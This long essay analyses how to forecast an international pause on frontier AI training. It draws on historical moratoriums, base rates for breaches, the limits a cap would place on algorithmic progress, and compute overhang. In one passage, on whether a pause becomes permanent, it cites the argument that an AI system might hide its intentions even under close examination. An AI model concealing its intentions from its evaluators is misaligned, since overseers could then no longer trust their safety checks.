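The most practical remedy needs no market. The forecaster lists the states of the world that would affect both the chance of a pause and the risk of catastrophe, forecasts the outcome with and without a pause in each, and averages the results using the chance of each state:

P(C | do(pause)) = sum over states of P(state) × P(C given pause and state)

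This is how the two-world example reached 12.4%. The method works only if the list of states includes every important factor that drives both the pause and the danger, and leaves out anything the pause itself would cause. For example, if a pause would drive companies into secrecy, a forecaster who compared only futures with the same number of secret AI programmes in 2029 would miss one of its main harms.

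The entry for a pause in the calm world is the hardest to fill in, because such a pause would rarely happen. The forecaster has to imagine governments halting a profitable industry without a scare. If they did so half-heartedly, more AI development might continue despite the pause than if it had followed a disaster. FutureSearch makes a similar point about charitable grants, where the effect depends on whether other donors are expected to respond. A forecaster estimating the causal effect of a pause should likewise state how the pause came about and who is free to react to it.

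A second remedy, proposed in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, is for traders to forecast today what the two conditional prices will be on the day before the decision. In its example, electing the Democrats would add three points more to economic growth than electing the Republicans, with or without an oil strike, but a strike would both raise growth and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets put the Democrats' advantage at only 1.4 points, because 37.5% of Republican victories come with oil, against about 6% of Democratic ones. By the day before the election, everyone knows whether oil has been found, so a forecast of that day's prices recovers the full three points.

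This also gives the right answer in the two-world example. The prices on the eve of the decision have a 30% chance of being 25 and 40 cents and a 70% chance of being 7 and 10, so they average 12.4 and 19 cents. But this works only if traders can see which world they are in. If the alarming evidence were a classified report that only governments had read, the prices on the eve of the decision would still be 22 and 16 cents. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade or publishing what they know, but it's hard to imagine the US or Chinese government agreeing to either.

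FutureSearch tries to get the same benefit by asking its AI forecaster to imagine advising a decision-maker who is about to choose. It trusts the answers only where one identifiable person decides, supplies the relevant context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the choice. The example pause fails nearly all of these tests because it has six members, starts more than a year from now and has nothing to stop a member from leaving. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own example of a US pause. A narrower question would come closer to meeting the conditions, such as what would happen if an American president with a finished treaty on the desk signed it this week.

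The cleanest remedy is to randomise the decision. If a coin flip decides whether the countries pause, the fact that they paused is not evidence of how dangerous the world was. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker first rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, they cancel all bets and choose freely, and on a 20 they let the bets stand and flip a coin. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes doing this in only 0.1% of cases and making the stakes a thousand times larger to keep traders interested. A commenter on that post points out that the scheme works only for people who opt in, so two nuclear powers would have to promise in advance to let a coin flip decide whether they pause work on such a valuable technology.

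Hanson suggests an easier method, rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In the two-world example, this moves the forecast without a pause only from 16.3% to 16.4%, because nearly all the futures without a pause still lack one for ordinary reasons, not because of the lottery. A comment under Hanson's post hints at a fix, a contract that counts only when the lottery made the decision. Its price would be about 36 cents in futures where the lottery blocked a pause and 22 cents where the pause went ahead, so it would correctly show that pausing helps. But governments frightened enough to sign a treaty would still have to abandon it one time in twenty, which they wouldn't do.

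A very close vote can sometimes substitute for a lottery, since chance more or less picks the winner. Hanson has proposed markets on elections that count only if the vote is almost tied. A similar contract could count only if the US Senate approved or rejected the treaty by a vote or two. But Dynomight warns that a close result can have effects of its own. For example, a pause that the Senate barely approved might be weaker than one with broad support. China's leaders are also unlikely to hold a vote close enough for this method to work.

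The inspectorate could randomise parts of a pause. For example, it could assign data centres by lot to monthly or quarterly visits, then audit them all at the end of the first year. If the audits found fewer breaches at the sites visited monthly, the more frequent visits would be the likely reason. This would give forecasters causal evidence about inspections, but they would still have no world without the pause to compare with when judging whether it prevented a catastrophe.

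## Using past moratoriums and arms agreements as evidence

Governments and scientists have previously agreed to stop dangerous work. A forecaster can use those cases to make a starting estimate of how likely the members of the example pause would be to keep to it, and how likely they would be to ever lift it.

The forecaster should decide what counts as a case before looking at how the cases turned out. Here, a case counts if people who could do something, and saw some benefit in it, agreed to stop or were made to stop because it was dangerous. The five cases below meet that test, and they consist of two halts within science and three agreements between states.

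### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, an American biochemist, was splicing genes from a tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that the spliced genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and endanger laboratory staff. Berg held off, but in 1973 another team put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop only the experiments that Berg's group thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

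Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued those rules in July 1976 and relaxed them once experience suggested the dangers were small.

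No inspectors checked for violations of the moratorium, so "universally observed" means only that no violations are known. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco found that they had broken the rules that replaced it by cloning a rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not fully approved.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium is probably the closest precedent for an AI pause, because rival powers stopped developing a decisive technology while they argued about inspections. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In August 1958 experts from both blocs concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next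 day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries hurried to test before the moratorium began on 31 October, and *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* counts 13 American tests in the last seven days.

The Soviet Union continued testing nuclear weapons into November 1958. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold off for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped that month.

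The three original countries also went another 20 months without a test explosion after the moratorium expired. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that it would end on 31 December and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, though only after giving notice. The three countries held off even though the Soviet Union had promised to refrain only while the Western powers did, and France, which had not joined the moratorium, began testing in 1960.

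The testing moratorium ended during a crisis over West Berlin. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided in July 1961 to resume testing, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person at the meeting to object openly. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August, and Time reported that the first explosion came 49 hours later. A week after the announcement, Khrushchev explained his decision to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. In the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he complains that the West answered his proposal for a German peace treaty with threats of war, and that nobody asked the French to stop testing. Khrushchev was defending himself to a critic, so his account calls for some skepticism. But Burr and Montford also link the collapse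 to Berlin, and add that the Soviet military had been pressing for tests.

The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, and the two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Britain was less eager to test. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds great reluctance in the government and no strong lobbying from soldiers or atomic scientists.

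In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that permanently banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Countries have nevertheless conducted fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945.

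### Biological weapons, from 1975

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, make or keep germ weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the original British draft. Countries began signing in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975.

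The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. In October 1989 the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain and described the work. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme, while Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, but the talks broke down, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

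Even the motive is uncertain. American agencies had used a double agent to falsely tell the Soviets that the United States still had a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a book Leitenberg co-wrote, suggests that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception didn't affect the decision.

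The treaty remains in force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the US State Department has found Russia, China and North Korea in violation of it.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing money for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious among mammals. The health department's announcement, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), tied the pause to a review of the risks. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish the review in 2015. The pause lasted until 19 December 2017, when NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal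 of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it because a new framework for reviewing such projects was ready.

The halt was also incomplete. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that, according to the NIH's director, the agency continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout. The agency approved these exceptions itself, so they don't count as breaches here.

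### The Montreal Protocol, from 1989

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it took effect in 1989. The main targets were CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had to stop producing them by 1996 and other countries by 2010, with minor exceptions, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

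In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and elsewhere reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

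### From cases to a base rate

The table sorts the five cases by outcome. A case can have more than one.

| Case | Broken openly | Violated secretly | Lifted as planned | Made permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | None known | Yes | No |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes, in 1961 | Suspected | No | In part, in 1963 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes, by the Soviet Union | No | Permanent from the start |
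| Gain-of-function funding | No | None known | Yes, two years late | No |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Yes, by factories | No | Permanent from the start |

Laplace's rule turns a count of past outcomes into a probability. If an outcome occurred in k of n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added numbers keep a forecaster from treating an outcome as certain just because it happened in every one of a few cases.

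Three of the five agreements were broken, openly or secretly, so the chance of a breach in the next one is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%, under Laplace's rule of succession. But two of the five, a letter from biologists and an American funding rule, may be weak evidence of how rival powers would behave. All three agreements between states were broken, and counting only those raises the chance to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

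Both calculations use the same history, but with so few cases, a defensible decision about which ones belong can change the answer by 23 points. Laplace's rule also assumes that the forecaster initially considers every underlying rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. On that assumption, three breaches in five cases leave a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 27% and 85%, so quoting 57% without that range gives a false impression of precision.

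The sample is also biased toward failure, since people remember agreements that failed dramatically. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and no country is known to have put one there. The 1996 test ban isn't legally in force, but the only countries known to have tested since it opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed it. Adding these two agreements to the three state agreements gives three breaches in five and brings the figure back down to 57%.

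The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it includes a secret violation only if somebody discovered it. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). If the accusation is true, the count is four in five and the figure is 71%.

### What counts as a breach

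Some entries in the table could reasonably be different. Khrushchev arguably broke no commitment when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, because the United States had declared the test moratorium expired 20 months earlier and the Soviet promise had depended on Western restraint, which France didn't show. The Soviet tests of November 1958 could also count as either a breach or a late start to the Soviet moratorium.

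*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how weapon designers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear laboratory, discovered in 1959 that four types of weapon already in service might not be safe in an accident. The moratorium on nuclear testing ruled out normal tests, so they secretly carried out 35 small experiments with explosives and nuclear material. The largest released nuclear energy equal to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower had approved the series, and Washington had ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". That seems fair, since the experiments could contribute almost nothing to new designs, but the US government was judging its own conduct in private. Members of an AI pause could face a similar temptation if they found a safety problem in an existing model that they could study only by training a larger one.

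In the CFC-11 case, factories broke the rules, and there's no good evidence that China's government told them to. The factories belong in the reference class for the example pause because its compliance question is whether "somebody in a member's territory" has exceeded the limit, but they wouldn't belong if the question were about cheating by governments.

An agreement can survive a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention survived the largest known violation of any agreement discussed here, and the Montreal Protocol continued after its parties dealt with violators. The nuclear testing moratorium survived the tests of November 1958 and collapsed only in 1961.

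| Outcome | All five cases | Agreements between states |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach | 3 of 5: 57% | 3 of 3: 80% |
| A breach by a government | 2 of 5: 43% | 2 of 3: 60% |
| Collapse of the agreement | 1 of 5: 29% | 1 of 3: 40% |

Someone who cites the 80% as the chance that a pause would fall apart has used the wrong row.

Parties to the two treaties have had decades to breach them, while the example pause lasts two years. Of the three cases, only the Biological Weapons Convention was clearly violated within two years of taking effect. By Laplace's rule of succession, one breach in three cases gives a 40% chance of a breach in that period, or 60% if the Soviet tests of November 1958 count as a second.

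Confirmation can take much longer. The Soviet germ programme violated the treaty for nearly 17 years before Yeltsin admitted it, and scientists took about six years to report the rise in CFC-11. By contrast, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced the Soviet tests of November 1958 within days. A forecaster estimating whether inspectors will confirm a breach before 2030 could therefore count none of these three cases as a timely confirmation, for a starting probability of 20%, or count one, for 40%. The forecaster should also expect much of the cheating to stay hidden past the deadline.

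### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that authorities tend either to lift moratoriums on technologies quickly or to turn them into indefinite bans. His examples of quickly lifted moratoriums included the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of indefinite bans included the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which the 1963 treaty made law, and the moratoriums on human cloning and heritable human gene editing.

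Barnett thought an AI pause could easily go the second way. An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so nobody could prove that a new one was safe. Governments would also be nervous about lifting the limit if capabilities were likely to jump once companies could use all their chips again (a claim that the next section examines). He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate covers every route to such restrictions, including strict regulation with no pause beforehand, so it isn't a forecast of how the example pause would end.

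The table supports only part of this argument. Two of its five cases were permanent by design, so they aren't evidence about whether temporary halts become permanent. Of the other three, the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts fit Barnett's first group, although "quickly" then has to cover both seven months and more than three years.

The nuclear moratorium fits neither group. It covered both underground and atmospheric tests, but it collapsed, and more than 200 explosions followed before the three governments agreed on a narrower permanent ban. Barnett's two paths don't include collapse. An AI pause that collapsed in the same way would end in a burst of training, perhaps followed later by a treaty that restricted only some training.

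None of the three temporary halts turned directly into a permanent ban, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next one would. Adding Barnett's other examples (genetic screening, cloning and gene editing) brings the count to two in six and the estimate to 38%. That's a substantial risk, but he chose those examples to illustrate the argument.

The conditions for ending a halt may be more informative than the count. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explains that the gain-of-function pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The biologists' moratorium was to last until a conference had assessed the hazards. Officials and scientists could meet both conditions by holding meetings and writing rules, without proving that the research was safe. When the NIH lifted its pause, CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function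 research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts still thought important questions were unanswered. MIRI's draft agreement sets a far harder test, a consensus that alignment methods work, so Barnett's worry applies much more strongly to it. The example pause ends automatically on 31 December 2029 unless governments act. That lowers the risk of permanence but doesn't remove it, since Eisenhower's moratorium continued for 20 months past its end date without being renewed.

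### The example of nuclear power

People who fear a permanent pause often point to nuclear power. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for cheap electricity, so it has reason to keep tightening the rules. American law still allows new reactors, yet the country's nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, then decided to close all its reactors. The last three shut in April 2023.

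There are good replies to both examples. An earlier German government had already agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, so the 2011 moratorium brought back a policy that many voters wanted. The moratorium is weak evidence that a temporary halt creates a permanent one, because the same public hostility can produce both. Japan, where the accident happened, took all its reactors offline but began restarting them in 2015. In the United States, high construction costs, cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged new plants, though strict rules account for some of the construction costs.

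China and South Korea kept building reactors, so no regulator could stop nuclear power everywhere. This argument is weaker for a multi-country pause, which is meant to bind the countries that would otherwise continue.

Supporters of a pause also point out that rules can be too loose as well as too strict. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone will accept a high risk of an overcautious regulator, while someone who expects mainly cheaper goods and better medicine won't. They disagree about how bad it would be if a pause became permanent. The nuclear example is evidence of how likely that is, and it shows that permanence is a real possibility in some countries but far from a general rule.

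### Adjusting for what is different about AI

Four differences between these cases and the example pause seem important enough to justify moving away from the base rate.

AI companies would give up far more money by pausing than the biologists of 1974 did, although Stanford applied for a patent on the new techniques during that moratorium. Homeland Security Newswire says that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were each preparing to raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. The CFC-11 case shows that even a modest saving over a legal substitute can tempt factories to break a ban. The greater commercial value of AI should therefore raise the forecast probability of a breach.

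**Number of actors.** Three countries could sustain the nuclear test moratorium, and a single agency could enforce much of the recombinant DNA rules by withholding grants. Frontier training is similarly concentrated for now, in a few companies and a short supply chain. But outsiders can weaken such an arrangement, as France did when its nuclear tests gave Khrushchev an excuse to resume Soviet testing. As training gets cheaper, more outsiders could weaken an AI pause in the same way.

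**Visibility.** The head of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests told AP that its network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. Germ laboratories gave off no such signal, and the Soviet Union hid dozens of them. AI falls between the two, because inspectors can find the huge data centre that a large training run needs, but a few researchers can improve an algorithm without outsiders noticing. Poor visibility also harms countries that comply. In the summer of 1961 American officials worried that the Soviets were already testing in secret, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, while the Pentagon argued that continued restraint endangered national security.

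**Danger to the holder.** Berg stopped partly because his own staff might get ill. Fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans, according to an estimate that Burr and Montford cite. That danger helps explain why the superpowers gave up atmospheric tests but kept underground ones. Leaders who believe that an advanced AI might escape its makers' control have a similar selfish reason to stop. But such a reason isn't always enough. The Soviet bioweapons programme continued for over a decade after anthrax leaked from a military plant in 1979 and killed more than 60 people nearby.

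A forecaster can combine these adjustments by converting the base rate into odds and multiplying. Suppose she is estimating the chance that somebody in a member's territory breaks the training limit during the two years, and starts from the 40% above, which is odds of 2 to 3. She judges that commercial value doubles the odds, that the small number of actors leaves them unchanged, that visible data centres and inspectors halve them, and that the danger to the holder cuts them by a quarter. This gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. These multipliers are guesses, and a second forecaster who thinks that commercial value quadruples the odds, and that leaders don't feel personally threatened by AI, gets 4 to 3, or 57%, from the same starting point.

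A forecaster can also count the same thing twice when using several multipliers. For example, the short supply chain keeps the number of actors low and makes them easier to watch. A forecaster who adjusted fully for both would be too optimistic about compliance. Writing down each multiplier at least lets other people see which one to dispute.

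## Forecasting AI progress during a pause and after it

Even if every member obeyed the example pause, AI would keep improving for those two years. The pause forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but companies could still buy chips, invent better algorithms, improve their training data and use existing models to do research. A forecaster has to estimate how much AI would improve under the limit, and then how fast it would improve once the limit ended.

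### What the limit would stop

The limit caps the size of each training run but not the number of runs. At the H100 speed used earlier, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in about a month, so a company with that many chips could train 24 models at the limit before the end of 2029.

Most research computing would probably stay legal too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what they spent on training the models they released. The final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Some of those experiments may have been large enough to exceed a cap on run size, and the figures measure dollars rather than operations,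 but researchers could clearly still do a lot of work under such a cap.

The example pause doesn't restrict data, which could matter a great deal. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that better data may account for most of what is called algorithmic progress. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces training examples for a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute. Existing models above the limit could act as teachers during the pause, so the treaty would have to specify whether a teacher's compute counts towards the limit. If it doesn't, companies could fairly quickly build legal models with existing frontier abilities, though copying a teacher's abilities would not by itself produce a model that surpasses it.

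Companies could also keep using AI models as researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this help would make progress accelerate on its own. Better algorithms affect the search for the next ones in two ways. They change how hard further improvements are to find, and they make AI models more capable and so more useful in research. In symbols, progress accelerates if

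(direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

where each effect is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that algorithms 1% more efficient speed up discovery by 0.3% directly and by 0.5% through better AI researchers. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. At 1.2 it would rise.

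This test suits a pause unusually well because it assumes that training compute and human labour stay fixed, and a limit on run size would nearly fix training compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress accelerates only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. At 9%, progress under the limit would gradually slow unless companies kept adding researchers and chips for experiments. If the figure passed 15% by 2028, progress could speed up even without larger training runs.

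### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, including the effect of improvements in data and in the later stages of training. The 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold, so the threefold figure used earlier is near the low end. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters if training the best model at the start of 2028 took ten times the compute limit.

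| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | When a run at the limit matches the old frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | After 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | After 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | After 1 year |
| 50-fold | 2,500-fold | After 7 months |

In the top two rows, no legal run would match the old frontier before the pause ended. In the bottom row, companies would pass it by August 2028.

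These rates all come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and they may not hold once that growth is limited. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Even after including improvements they hadn't tested themselves, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scales.

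Most of the missing gain seems to come from techniques that help more as training runs get bigger. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If these results are extrapolated to the scale of 2023, that switch and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the 88% is shaky. But if it is even roughly right, much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, and that part would stop under a fixed limit on their size.

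In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models, and estimated the compute that researchers used to develop each one. (Matthew Barnett, who wrote about moratoriums, is a different author.) About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s and the number of operations it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But the compute used to develop new techniques has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 FLOP, excluding techniques that need almost none. That is well below the example limit but equal to the upper limit in MIRI's draft, which could therefore hinder many more inventions.

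These counts leave out failed experiments and later checks that a technique still helps in a large model. Barnett also looked only at the first stage of training. His findings are still compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. For example, Barnett estimates that the transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, but most of the transformer's advantage appeared only in far larger runs. Researchers working under a limit could probably still invent a technique as important as the transformer, but it is much less certain whether they would recognize its importance or how much it would help them before the limit lifted.

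The effect of the pause therefore depends more on the size of the experiments researchers need than on the total amount of compute. If they mainly need many small experiments, the example pause hardly restricts them, and a growing stock of chips helps them. If they need experiments close to the size of frontier models, the limit is a serious obstacle. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily extra research labour (human or AI) can replace compute in both cases. In the basic model, labour can readily replace compute. Once the model accounts for the growing cost of frontier-scale experiments, it hardly can. There is too little data on companies' compute and wages to tell which version is right.

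*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows, so halving the growth of all research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the paper forecasts that AI able to do month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 rather than 2029.

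The example pause would restrict training runs but not experiments, a case the model also covers. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for training compute, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold for algorithmic efficiency. If training runs stopped growing but experiments continued as before, the time horizon would grow at about 47% of its old rate. A limit below the existing frontier would delay progress more, since companies would first have to get back to that frontier. The model assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, so 47% is too low if the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe becomes strong.

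### Chip export controls as a partial test

No country has capped training runs, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which provides some evidence of how researchers fare with less compute. Barnett predicted in 2025 that the controls probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress in China, because the chips already there were enough for most experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicted that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't close the gap by learning from them. A company that copies a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime.

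So far Chinese companies have kept progressing but have not caught up. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

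A simple calculation suggests how much copying may matter. In Plan A's figures, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports them, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. If research speed grows as the square root of compute, a country with a tenth of the compute works about 3.2 times more slowly. If China had started level with the United States in late 2022 and worked alone at that speed, it would now be about 2.7 years behind. The actual gap is closer to half a year. The calculation is crude, because China didn't start level and didn't face a tenfold disadvantage throughout, but copying probably explains a good part of the difference. Nobody has directly measured the share of a follower's progress that comes from copying, but *Agreements Have a Clock* infers from a 12-month catch-up time that it is 94% if the lead is four months,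 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight.

Weak enforcement of chip controls could also explain why Chinese models are close behind the leading ones. Forethought notes that the chipmaker Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips. Because copying and weak enforcement could both explain the small gap, it is poor evidence that a limit on everyone would fail. Under the example pause, the leaders would stop making larger models too, so their rivals would soon run out of new things to copy.

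### Restricting research as well

Governments that want slower progress than the example pause allows could limit research compute directly. The AI Futures Project modelled two ways of doing this in the United States, both starting when AI can fully automate software engineering.

In the first, companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The modelling assumes that the safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that an unrestricted company spends half its compute on capability research and takes 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. In that paper's formula, cutting the share from 50% to an effective 10% lengthens the 18 months to about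 28. Without the contribution from safety research, it would be about 33. These figures come from a simpler model than the AI Futures Project's and depend on the square-root rule.

The second option bars companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. This slows progress less than the compute shares do at low capability levels and more at high ones. A nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one when models improve slowly, but far behind it when they improve fast. The AI Futures Project would rather slow progress later, when it thinks the danger is greatest. It also notes that people who doubt AI will improve rapidly can accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect.

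By October 2028, the nine-month rule would add little to the example pause, because every model trained before the pause would be old enough to use. The compute shares would have an effect throughout the pause, since they would shrink the experiments that the example pause doesn't restrict. In the extreme version, companies must devote all their compute to customers, which stops frontier training entirely. Even then, the AI Futures Project warns, companies might generate training data in advance, and human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

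### Compute overhang

Some people fear that a pause would make later progress dangerously fast because of compute overhang, the compute that accumulates while training is restricted. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months. In its example of a two-year pause, compute doubles four times, so companies would end the pause with 16 times as much as they had at the start. If research capacity grows as the square root of compute, it would quadruple. The growth in compute would also shorten the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance.

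The result depends heavily on how many chips factories make during the pause.

| Chip supply during the pause | Compute at the end | Research capacity | Time to do a year's research at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | 16 times | 4 times | 3 months |
| Compute doubles every year | 4 times | 2 times | 6 months |
| Factories keep to their late-2027 output | 3 times | 1.7 times | 7 months |
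| No new chips | Unchanged | Unchanged | 12 months |

The third row assumes that compute doubled in the six months before the pause, so factories supplied half the stock at the start of the pause in that time. Two more years at the same output add twice that starting stock.

Without a pause, companies would have at least as many chips by the end of 2029, but would be using them on models two years more advanced. After a pause, they would resume from the capabilities of early 2028 with the hardware of late 2029. Suppose that they make no progress during the pause, that compute doubles every six months before and after it, and that AI gives no extra help with research. Work that would take a year at the pace of early 2028 would then take about nine months without a pause, since capacity keeps growing, and a little under three months after one. A 24-month pause would therefore delay its completion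 by about 18 months.

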